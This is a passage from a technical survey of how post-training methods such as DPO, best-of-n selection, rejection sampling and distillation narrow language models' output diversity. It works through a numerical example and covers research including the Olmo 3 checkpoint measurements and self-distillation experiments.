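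*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio of two answers' probabilities and not either probability itself. With too few comparisons, many models fit the data equally well, and the KL term doesn't determine which of them training produces. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the solution is unique when the compared answers include everything the reference model can produce, and they give a three-answer example with infinitely many solutions when one answer is missing from the comparisons. No dataset of comparisons contains every answer a language model could write, so the objection applies to practical training.

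### A sweep of β in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested how well β controls the drift from the reference model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, another pairwise loss. For each they tried seven values of β, training for one pass through the data. They measured KL divergence and how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to those in the dataset, but not entropy.

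The final KL divergence clearly depended on β under all three losses, so fixed winners did not make β irrelevant within one epoch. But at the same β, the smallest model drifted much further than the larger ones, and models trained with IPO generally drifted less than those trained with DPO. Divergence also kept rising during the epoch. Runs with weak penalties produced their best summaries after only a quarter of the data and then got worse, which gives a developer a reason to stop early.

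Readers can therefore infer little about the final divergence from a published β for a DPO stage unless the developer also gives the loss, the model size and the stopping point. Even the exact divergence would not determine the model's output entropy.

### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the pair. Razin and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement.

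Suppose the data for the running example compare only A with B, and that the optimal gap is again 1.69. The loss sets the odds of A against B at 7.26 to 1 but places no direct constraint on C or D. All three of these distributions fit the data equally well:

| A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.784 | 0.108 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| 0.615 | 0.085 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.06 | 0.16 |
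| 0.193 | 0.027 | 0.750 | 0.030 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In the last row, A has lost half its original probability, although annotators preferred it to B in most comparisons. The entropy is the same as in the first row, but most of the probability is on C, which no annotator saw. The paper by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues has a more extreme example, with three answers and two comparisons of the first two that contradict each other. A model that always gives the third answer has as low a DPO loss as one that splits its output evenly between the first two. The two models have entropies of 0 and 0.69 nats, although the data and β are the same.

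Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that real models behave this way even in very simple conditions. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-token answers. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token before DPO and after its largest drop.

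| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Before | After largest drop | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Forms of both "no" and "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

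Token entropy can change considerably when probability moves to other forms of the same word, even though the meaning stays the same. Entropy can't distinguish this from a shift in probability from "No" to "Yes", which reverses the model's answer.

Razin and colleagues attribute the effect to how a model represents tokens. The model has a vector for the current context and one for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the context vector. In a simplified analysis, a DPO step moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's, which also raises the score of any other token whose vector points in that direction. If the preferred and rejected tokens are similar, much of what their vectors share cancels in the subtraction, and the remaining direction may point towards the vector of an unrelated or opposite token.

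For longer answers, they measure how similar the two answers' internal representations are with a score they call CHES. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement. When they used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented this drop and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss. Changing the loss to IPO did not prevent displacement in the single-token experiments.

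However, a falling probability for preferred answers isn't always a problem. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers before DPO, so those answers start out unusually likely, and almost any movement away from the reference lowers their average log-probability. In the Pythia experiments, summaries improved at first as this log-probability fell, and got worse only later.

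### Typicality bias

Annotators may also agree for reasons that have little to do with quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer familiar and predictable text, which they call typicality bias. They model the reward behind annotators' choices as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y) + c,

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias and c is a constant for each prompt. The probability that a pretrained model gives to an answer serves as the measure of familiarity. In the closed-form optimum, the middle term becomes exp[(α/β) ln π_ref(y)], which is π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Multiplying by the original π_ref(y) gives

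π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so likely answers become even more likely relative to unlikely ones, even when all are equally useful. Without this bias, four equally useful answers would keep their entropy of 1.28 nats at every β. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.2, γ is 3.85, the four probabilities become 0.712, 0.235, 0.049 and 0.003, and the entropy falls to 0.75 nats. The odds of B against D rise to 69 to 1, whereas a reward for A alone would leave them at 3 to 1.

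The exponent depends only on α/β, so halving both the bias α and the penalty strength β leaves it unchanged. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias, because the bias is part of the preferences themselves. DPO can preserve it too, since it fits those preferences directly.

For evidence, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, which rates answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers were to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the answer that was more likely under a base model had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A difference of one standard deviation in likelihood raised the more likely answer's odds of having the higher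 helpfulness rating by 42% to 47%. In a separate test on four preference datasets, five other base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs.

These results support a positive α, but they don't separate familiarity from writing quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may give the better-written one a higher probability. GPT-4 labeled one of the four datasets, so the pattern isn't limited to human annotators.

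The size of the effect is harder to establish because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The two agree only for answers one token long. If the four answers were each ten tokens long, an estimate of 0.57 per token would correspond to α = 0.057 in the formula. At β = 0.2, γ would then be 1.29 and the entropy 1.23 nats, only slightly below the reference model's 1.28. For answers of several hundred tokens, the same calculation gives almost no sharpening. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect much better than any particular exponent, and a reader can't use the published α to correct a released model's entropy and then solve for β.

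## Rejection sampling and best-of-n selection

A developer can also narrow a model's output without using a KL penalty at any stage. For each prompt, the developer samples n answers, scores them and keeps the best one. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the kept answers and may repeat the process with the new model. The selection step is called best-of-n, and training on the selected answers is usually called rejection sampling. The score can come from a program, a reward model or a person, as in FeedME, where labelers rated the answers. Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 models on best-of-n samples over several rounds, according to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024).

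### An exact match with penalized training

Suppose the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model answers correctly with probability p. All n samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so best-of-n returns a correct answer with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The score can't distinguish between correct answers or between wrong ones. If the developer breaks ties at random, the proportions within each group match those in the reference model.

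In the running example p is 0.4. Best-of-3 therefore returns A with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, and B, C and D share the remaining 0.216 in their old proportions of 3 to 2 to 1. That gives 0.108, 0.072 and 0.036, exactly the distribution that penalized training reaches at a tilt of θ = 1.69. Other values of n match other penalties:

| n | Probability of A | Entropy (nats) | β that gives the same distribution |
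|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.640 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.870 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.983 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The match is exact because a reward with only two values leaves the exponential tilt a single thing to change, the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one. Selection changes the same odds. A student that learned the best-of-3 samples perfectly would agree with the penalized model on every answer, so even a full list of its probabilities for this prompt couldn't show which method the developer had used. (The matching β depends on p as well as n, so it varies from prompt to prompt.)

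A stricter version of the procedure discards every answer that fails the test. All the training examples for this prompt are then A, and a student that learned them perfectly would have zero entropy. If the developer mixes them with ordinary samples from the reference model, the result depends on the proportions. With 64% filtered answers and 36% ordinary samples, A's share is 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.4 = 0.784, and the other three shares are again 0.108, 0.072 and 0.036. The proportions of the dataset produce these shares, but the reader would attribute them to β.

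### Finer scores and the KL formula

A reward model usually gives every answer a different score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the best-of-n distribution for this case. Let F(y) be the reference model's probability of producing an answer that scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) its probability of producing one that scores strictly lower. The best of n samples is y when all n score no higher than y but not all of them score lower, so

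π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

If the scores rank A first, then B, C and D, best-of-3 gives them probabilities of 0.784, 0.189, 0.026 and 0.001. A's probability is the same as with a pass/fail score, but the entropy is 0.61 nats instead of 0.74, because selection now also favours B over C and C over D.

When there are very many possible answers and each is rare, it is easier to work with percentiles. Let u be the share of reference samples that score below a given answer. Best-of-n multiplies the answer's probability by n uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers gives

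KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.40 nats at n = 10. Gao and colleagues used it to compare best-of-n and PPO on a common scale, with n as high as 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The true divergence stays below ln 2 (0.69 nats) for every n, while the formula grows without limit. With the pass/fail score in the running example, best-of-10 has a true divergence of 0.88 nats instead of 1.40. They also show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference model's most likely answer. For n = 10 and answers with a probability of at most one in a million, the error is less than 0.0002 nats, so the formula is safe for long free-form text but misleading for short answers.

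The formula also limits how much of a drop in entropy a single round of selection can explain. If the selected answers are on average as likely under the reference model as ordinary samples, their entropy falls by exactly the KL divergence. Best-of-10 then removes 1.40 nats from the entropy over whole answers, which is less than 0.003 nats per token for a 500-token answer. Even n = 60,000 removes only about 0.02 nats per token. A large drop in token entropy on long answers therefore needs another cause, such as many rounds of selection or a score that tends to be higher for answers already likely under the reference model.

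### How close best-of-n comes to the penalized optimum

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it selects the same answer if every reward is multiplied by ten. That change would greatly alter the result of penalized training at a fixed β. The two methods therefore can't match for every reward, and several papers have examined how much they differ.

Gui and colleagues compare best-of-n with exponential tilting by win rate, the probability that a model's answer scores at least as high as one from the reference model. The win rate for best-of-n is n/(n + 1). They show that an exponential tilt whose reward is the percentile u gives the highest win rate at a given KL divergence, and that best-of-n falls short of it by less than one percentage point, with the largest gap at n = 2. At n = 10, the win rates are 90.91% for best-of-n and 90.95% for the optimal tilt, which corresponds to β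 = 0.09 for a reward running from 0 to 1. The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 0.005 nats. A developer using best-of-10 can therefore get nearly the same model as one trained with β = 0.09 without ever setting a KL coefficient.

With an ordinary reward in place of the percentile, the result depends on how the scores are distributed. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) consider answers of m tokens and let the number of samples grow exponentially with m, so that both methods have the same KL budget. They prove that the divergence between best-of-n and the penalized optimum, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows. The proof assumes that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) reach the same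 conclusion with a more realistic first assumption, that each token depends on a fixed number of earlier tokens. Both results concern the divergence per token, so the divergence over a whole answer could still grow with its length.

Yang and colleagues tested finite cases by drawing reference models and rewards at random. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the divergence between the two methods never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats, but that limit offers little assurance for the running example, where the whole change is 0.31.

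Balasundaram and Rameshwar also work out when best-of-n matches the tilt exactly for distinct scores. Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by n uⁿ⁻¹ and the tilt multiplies it by exp(θr)/Z, so the reward has to equal a constant plus (n − 1)/θ times ln u. This requires u, the share of reference answers scoring below a given level, to fall exponentially as the level drops from the maximum. Real reward models are unlikely to meet this condition exactly. The theorem does not cover pass/fail scores, because they produce ties, but the two methods still match there for the simpler reason given above.

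Under what it calls strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates the best-of-n distribution by a tilt whose effective β is roughly σ/√(2 ln n) for large n, where σ is a scale that depends on the prompt. This β falls very slowly as n grows.

There is less experimental evidence than theory. Aouad and colleagues applied best-of-n and exponential tilting to the same pools of 8,192 responses for each of 128 prompts. The highest gold reward followed their scaling law about equally well for both methods (R² of 0.992 and 0.991 with the smallest proxy model). But this result compares only rewards, and two distributions with the same reward can have different entropies.

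Gao and colleagues found that PPO, as run in practice, used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement in reward. They measured best-of-n with a formula that Beirami and colleagues later showed to be an upper bound, so the true gap is at least as large as they reported. When one model has diverged further from its reference than another, the cause may therefore be the choice of algorithm rather than the penalty.

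### What the student learns

The exact match assumed that the student reproduces the selected distribution perfectly, but in practice the student may learn too little. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the best of eight samples for dialogue and summarization prompts, and saw only marginal improvement over the reference model. They attribute this to inefficient use of data, since the method discards seven of every eight answers. A model trained this way could keep much more of its entropy than the best-of-8 formula predicts.

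If the training set has one selected answer per prompt, the fine-tuning loss for that prompt is lowest when the student gives that answer a probability of 1. A student that trains on the same data repeatedly for long enough can memorize these answers and lose nearly all its entropy on those prompts, whatever n was. The match with penalized training holds for a student that sees many selected samples, either for the same prompt or for prompts similar enough that it has to generalize.

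Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, combines supervised fine-tuning on the best of the n answers with the IPO loss on the best and worst, to get more from the same samples. It came much closer to the true best-of-n distribution. DPO and IPO models with comparable win rates departed further from the reference on other attributes, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length.

The IPO part of BoNBoN does contain a β, but the number of samples determines it:

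β = 1 / [2(n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))].

At n = 8 this is about 0.028. That value results only from the developer drawing eight samples, though a reader who found it in a configuration file might take it for a deliberately weak penalty.

### Repeated rounds

Developers can repeat the process, sampling from the fine-tuned model each time, a method known as expert iteration. If scores are pass/fail and each fine-tuned model perfectly learns the distribution of selected samples, the share of wrong answers falls from q to qⁿ in the first round and from qⁿ to (qⁿ)ⁿ in the second. Then k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-nᵏ. The same holds for distinct scores, because each round raises their cumulative distribution function F to the power n.

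Three rounds of best-of-2 are therefore equivalent to best-of-8, and reduce the running example's entropy to 0.10 nats. Each round makes only a small change, since the divergence between successive models is at most ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.19 nats, but ten rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024. Repeatedly resetting the reference model in reinforcement learning has the same cumulative effect.

Retaining some original data keeps A's share from drifting toward 1. Suppose half the training examples in every round are ordinary samples from the original reference model and half are best-of-3 selections from the current model. A's share then settles at 0.684, where the entropy is 0.94 nats. Penalized training with β = 0.85 would reach the same four probabilities.

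*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which people select the samples. Its motivating case is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures per request. The user enlarges a favourite, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects only the enlarged pictures. In the paper's setup, a user sees K samples and picks one, with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the sample's reward to the user. The next model trains on the picks.

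As K becomes large, one round multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r) and rescales, so t rounds multiply it by exp(tr). This is the closed-form optimum of KL-penalized training with

β = 1/t.

Nobody in this process computes a reward or a KL divergence, but an outsider would infer a KL coefficient of one divided by the number of retraining rounds. With r = 1 for A and 0 for the rest, the entropy falls from 1.28 nats to 1.01 after one round and 0.62 after two. Each round has a weaker effect when there are fewer candidates. With K = 4, as on Midjourney, A's share after the first round is 0.58, compared with 0.64 as K grows large.

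Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the model trains only on selected samples, the expected reward rises to its maximum and the variance of the reward vanishes. The final distribution is the initial one restricted to the highest-scoring outputs. These outputs keep their original relative proportions, as outputs with equal reward do at the penalized optimum. Ferbach and colleagues also show that mixing in reference data limits the KL divergence from the reference. With λ parts of selected samples to one part of reference data, and λ below 1/(K − 1), the divergence never exceeds −ln(1 − λ(K − 1)), which is 0.69 nats for K = 2 and λ = 1/2.

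They tested the theory on an image generator pretrained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images, selected 2,500 and retrained the model on them. When the reward was five times a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes. A second experiment rewarded the classifier's confidence in its predicted class. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the class proportions still became steadily more uneven because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. When they retrained on two real images for every selected one, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose.

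These experiments used images, with a classifier standing in for the users. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reproduced the shift towards airplanes and found that a limited amount of real data did not protect the model when an adversary manipulated the selections. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to users whose preferences change with the model. It includes tests on news text with GPT-2, a small early language model, and lists diversity collapse among the risks. The evidence for large language models is still mostly mathematical.

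### Sharpening without an outside score

A model can also score its own answers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines sharpening as any process that tilts a base model towards responses with a higher "self-reward", a measure of certainty computed from the model itself. One simple self-reward is the log-probability the model assigns to its answer. This score ranks the four answers in the order A, B, C, D, so best-of-3 gives the distribution with 0.61 nats of entropy. A developer could then fine-tune the model on those selections, which the paper describes as a way to avoid searching for high-certainty answers each time someone uses the model.

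Power sampling, which Karan and Du applied to base models in 2025, sharpens the output distribution without training. It draws whole answers with probability proportional to π_ref(y)^α, with α above 1, which has the same sharpening effect as typicality bias. The resulting distribution is also the optimum of KL-penalized training when the reward is the answer's log-probability under π_ref and β is 1/(α − 1). At α = 3.9, the running example's entropy is again 0.74 nats, although the four probabilities differ from the trained model's.

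Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which raises each token's probability to a power separately. Suppose an answer can begin with X, which has probability 0.4 and only one continuation, or with Y, which has probability 0.6 and three equally likely continuations. The complete answers have probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Squaring these and rescaling raises the probability of the X answer to 0.57. Squaring the token probabilities instead lowers it to 0.31, because Y is the more likely first token. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* accordingly treats low-temperature sampling and other token-by-token methods as only heuristics for sharpening whole answers.

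Sharpening improves accuracy only where the answers a model is more certain of are also more likely to be correct. The paper acknowledges that this was not guaranteed in advance, but takes the success of earlier self-training methods as strong evidence that it often holds. Cui and colleagues' results on base models also support this. Where it doesn't hold, sharpening lowers entropy just as much. If D were the right answer in the running example, power sampling with α = 3.9 would reduce the chance of getting it from 10% to 0.3%.

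## Distillation and synthetic training data

Rejection sampling narrows a model's range of answers by training it on its own best ones. Distillation instead trains a model, the student, to reproduce the answers of another model, the teacher. If the teacher's answers vary little, the student's will too, even if the student is trained with no KL penalty and no reward.

### How a student copies its teacher

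The simplest form of distillation is SFT on text the teacher has written. Let q(y) be the teacher's probability for answer y and π(y) the student's. Over many samples, the fine-tuning loss averages

−Σ q(y) ln π(y) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ π).

The first term on the right is the teacher's entropy, which the student can't change, so the loss is lowest when the divergence is zero. The student then has the same probabilities and entropy as the teacher. In the running example, a student that learns perfectly from the trained model ends with probabilities of 0.784, 0.108, 0.072 and 0.036 and an entropy of 0.74 nats, whatever its entropy was before.

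A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match the whole next-token distribution at each position. The target is the same as in training on sampled text, but each token provides more information. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for it. The loss is then usually the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ q), which is also zero only when the two models agree.

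The choice of loss matters more when there are several teachers. Suppose a second teacher has the first one's probabilities in reverse order, so D has 0.784 and A has 0.036. Each teacher's entropy is 0.74 nats. SFT on an equal mix of their answers leads to the average of their probabilities (0.41, 0.09, 0.09, 0.41), which has an entropy of 1.16 nats. Minimizing the average of KL(π ‖ q) over the two teachers leads to their rescaled geometric mean (0.33, 0.17, 0.17, 0.33), which has an entropy of 1.34 nats. A student can therefore be more varied than either teacher if the two are very different, but not if they favour the same answers.

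Any KL penalty in this history was part of the teacher's training. If the teacher was trained with β = 0.59, the student learns probabilities that depend on that choice, but the student's developer never chose a β. The penalty also tied the teacher to its own reference model, not to the student's. Suppose the student's base model gave A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. After distillation, the student's KL divergence from that base is 1.36 nats, although the teacher is only 0.31 nats from its own reference. The student's divergence is larger because the two base models differ, not because the penalty was weaker.

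### Temperature, truncation and filtering

The student learns the distribution of its training examples, which can differ from the teacher's. A developer may sample the teacher at a temperature T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p and discards the rest. The developer may then filter out wrong or low-quality answers. The table shows the resulting targets for one-token answers in the running example.

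| Teacher | Treatment of its samples | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | None | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.28 |
| Reference model | T = 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Reference model | T = 0.6, top-p = 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Reference model | Filter removes 82% of wrong answers | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| Trained model | None | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
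| Trained model | T = 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 1.06 |

With top-p sampling, D never appears in the training data. The filter in the fourth row uses rejection sampling to reproduce the trained model's distribution without any reinforcement learning, keeping every A and about 18% of the other answers. Sampling the trained model at a high temperature gives a student whose outputs are more varied than its teacher's. Even someone who knew the teacher's β exactly would therefore need to know the sampling settings and the filter to predict the student's entropy.

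### Where the Olmo 3 models lost their diversity

Few developers release enough of their training pipeline for outsiders to see where output diversity is lost. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, having released its Olmo 3 models with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used these checkpoints to measure diversity after each stage.

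They tested 13 models with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the others belong to three lines:

- **Think** (three checkpoints) learned to reason step by step. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- **Instruct** (three checkpoints) went through the same stages to give direct answers. Its SFT data came from more sources, including several GPT models.
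- **RL-Zero** (six models) went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks covered summarization, programming, mathematics, instruction following, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers at T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.95, and removed any reasoning that preceded the final answer. Their four metrics were variety of wording, variety of meaning (the average distance between embeddings), how far answers contradicted one another, and the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct answers computed from the same embeddings.

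The table gives the average change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think's largest loss came from SFT, which has no KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to cross-entropy training, which makes the student reproduce a narrow mixture, since two teachers from related lines of training cover only a small part of the possible answers. One of these teachers is closely related to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with β = 0.001. DeepSeek's penalties could affect Olmo only through the text that teacher generated.

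DPO was the only stage in the Think and Instruct lines with a coefficient β, and its data was synthetic too. For Think, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer to each prompt from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. Every pair therefore had a fixed winner, and with fixed winners a DPO model's final state depends heavily on when training stops. The researchers controlled the total amount of optimization by varying the learning rate and dataset size.

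### How far the Olmo comparison can go

The pattern fits the two-teacher explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate the number of teachers, because the Think and Instruct datasets also differ in sources, tasks and format. Instruct's SFT also started from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. That checkpoint had 38% of the base model's diversity, and Instruct had 62% after its own SFT. The −38 in the table is the change from the base model, although diversity rose by 24 points during Instruct's SFT. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that this rise partly reflects the retraining of a collapsed model. They say that the location of the collapse "co-varies" with the data, and leave direct experiments on the data to future work. All 13 models are also from one family and the same size.

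The percentages measure variety of meaning, not output entropy, which also depends on wording. On story prompts, Think's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Sampling temperature matters less here, since moving the base model from its recommended settings to those used in the study reduced its variety of meaning by 11% on average, compared with the 62% loss.

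Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on only the correct answers for tasks where answers can be checked. About 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test and 57% to 64% on mathematics, but only 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another. A model's output becomes less varied when it stops giving wrong answers, whatever KL penalty strength β its developer used.

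They also tested whether the reasoning format itself was responsible for the lost diversity, by making the Think models answer without reasoning first. They report that diversity did not recover on any task. That holds for mathematics and programming, but in their own figures for the three summarization tasks, the final Think model's variety of meaning rose from 0.161 to 0.323, 0.091 to 0.220 and 0.092 to 0.167. The summaries were also much worse, so some of the added variety may be errors. Even so, changing the prompt format roughly doubled the model's measured diversity on these tasks without changing its weights or training history.

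### Reinforcement learning at β = 0

The Olmo team used no KL penalty in the reinforcement-learning stage. Ettinger and colleagues explain that leaving it out allows less restricted updates and did not cause over-optimization or instability. They trained RL-Zero with the same algorithm, changing only the response length and the evaluation settings. (Their chapter on RL-Zero doesn't separately discuss the two variants that the team later trained for longer.) The models that kept about 93% of the base model's diversity were therefore trained without a KL penalty (β = 0). A reader who took high diversity as a sign of a strong penalty would wrongly conclude that these models were the most tightly constrained.

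This doesn't show that the missing penalty protected their diversity, because Think and Instruct also had β = 0 at this stage. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that algorithmic changes, such as removing KL penalties entirely, appear necessary to raise the final level of diversity, but none of the Olmo reinforcement-learning runs had a penalty for comparison. The Olmo team also raised the upper clipping limit and dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, both of which can affect entropy.

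A simpler explanation is that most of the RL-Zero models had not changed much. Their first answers to school mathematics problems were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A model that stays close to its starting point keeps most of its variety at any β. The longer-trained programming variant is a partial exception. It solved about 66% of problems on the HumanEval programming test, far more than the base model, and its outputs overall were no less varied in meaning (0.44 against 0.41). But its correct programs were less varied than the base model's (0.07 against 0.12).

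The reward also affected diversity. RL-Zero models trained with β = 0 kept about 99% of the base model's diversity when rewarded for following formatting instructions and 88% when rewarded for writing working code.

### A model that teaches itself

In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) study a version in which the model answers a question several times and a program checks the answers. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model whose prompt includes one of the correct answers as a demonstration. The student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own answers.

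For their theory, they keep the teacher fixed as the reference model with a demonstration d in its prompt. The student minimizes

average over d of KL(π ‖ π_ref(· | d)) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Both terms contain Σ π ln π, so together they contribute it 1 + β times. Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimum

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(s(y)/(1 + β)),

where s(y) is the average over demonstrations of ln[π_ref(y | d)/π_ref(y)]. It measures how much more likely the teacher finds an answer after seeing a correct one. The formula resembles the optimum of penalized reinforcement learning, but s(y) replaces the reward and 1 + β replaces β. Even at β = 0 the tilt is finite, because the teacher's own probabilities limit it.

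The important difference is that s(y) favours, among equally correct answers, the one that more closely resembles the typical demonstration, whereas a pass/fail reward leaves their odds unchanged at the optimum. Suppose A and B are both correct and serve as demonstrations in proportion to their probabilities. Each demonstration multiplies the teacher's weight on the demonstrated answer by 9 and on the other correct answer by 3, and leaves the weight on wrong answers unchanged. At β = 0, the odds of A against B rise from 1.33 to 1.56, because A serves as the demonstration more often. If each student becomes the next teacher and supplies new demonstrations, the effect compounds, and the odds reach about 10 to 1 after five rounds.

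Nicolicioiu and colleagues show this feedback in a toy problem with 100 possible actions in four equal groups, two of which earn a reward. GRPO covered both rewarded groups whenever β was above zero. Self-distillation collapsed to the group that the starting model slightly preferred, at every penalty strength they tried. Under their own formula, the trained model approaches the reference model as β grows, and the reference model covers both groups. Their conclusion that no amount of KL regularization would undo the loop therefore can't hold for arbitrarily large β. Still, the experiment shows that a penalty strong enough to preserve variety under GRPO can fail to do so under self-distillation.

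They then compared the two methods on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The table gives averages over the four subjects and three runs.

| Model | Method | First answer correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
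| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation did better on the first answer but gained less from further attempts, which suggests that its answers to the same question were more alike. Averaging over three teachers with different demonstrations hardly changed this. In materials science, however, the self-distilled Olmo model was ahead on both measures.

Token entropy would have misled an observer here. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models, even though drawing more samples from them solved fewer additional problems. On a second task, finding paths through a graph, they had lower token entropy. A valid path could run through nodes named after birds or nodes named after fruit, for example, so Nicolicioiu and colleagues could count distinct strategies directly. The self-distilled models used the fewest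 strategies and failed on harder graphs that required a wider range of routes.

In a further test, the students learned from more varied demonstrations, produced by separate models trained with a reward for diversity, but still used few strategies. The theory doesn't fully cover these experiments because it assumes a fixed teacher, and their teacher changed along with the student. A changing teacher would probably make the feedback stronger, as the five-round calculation suggests.

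### Repeated training on generated text

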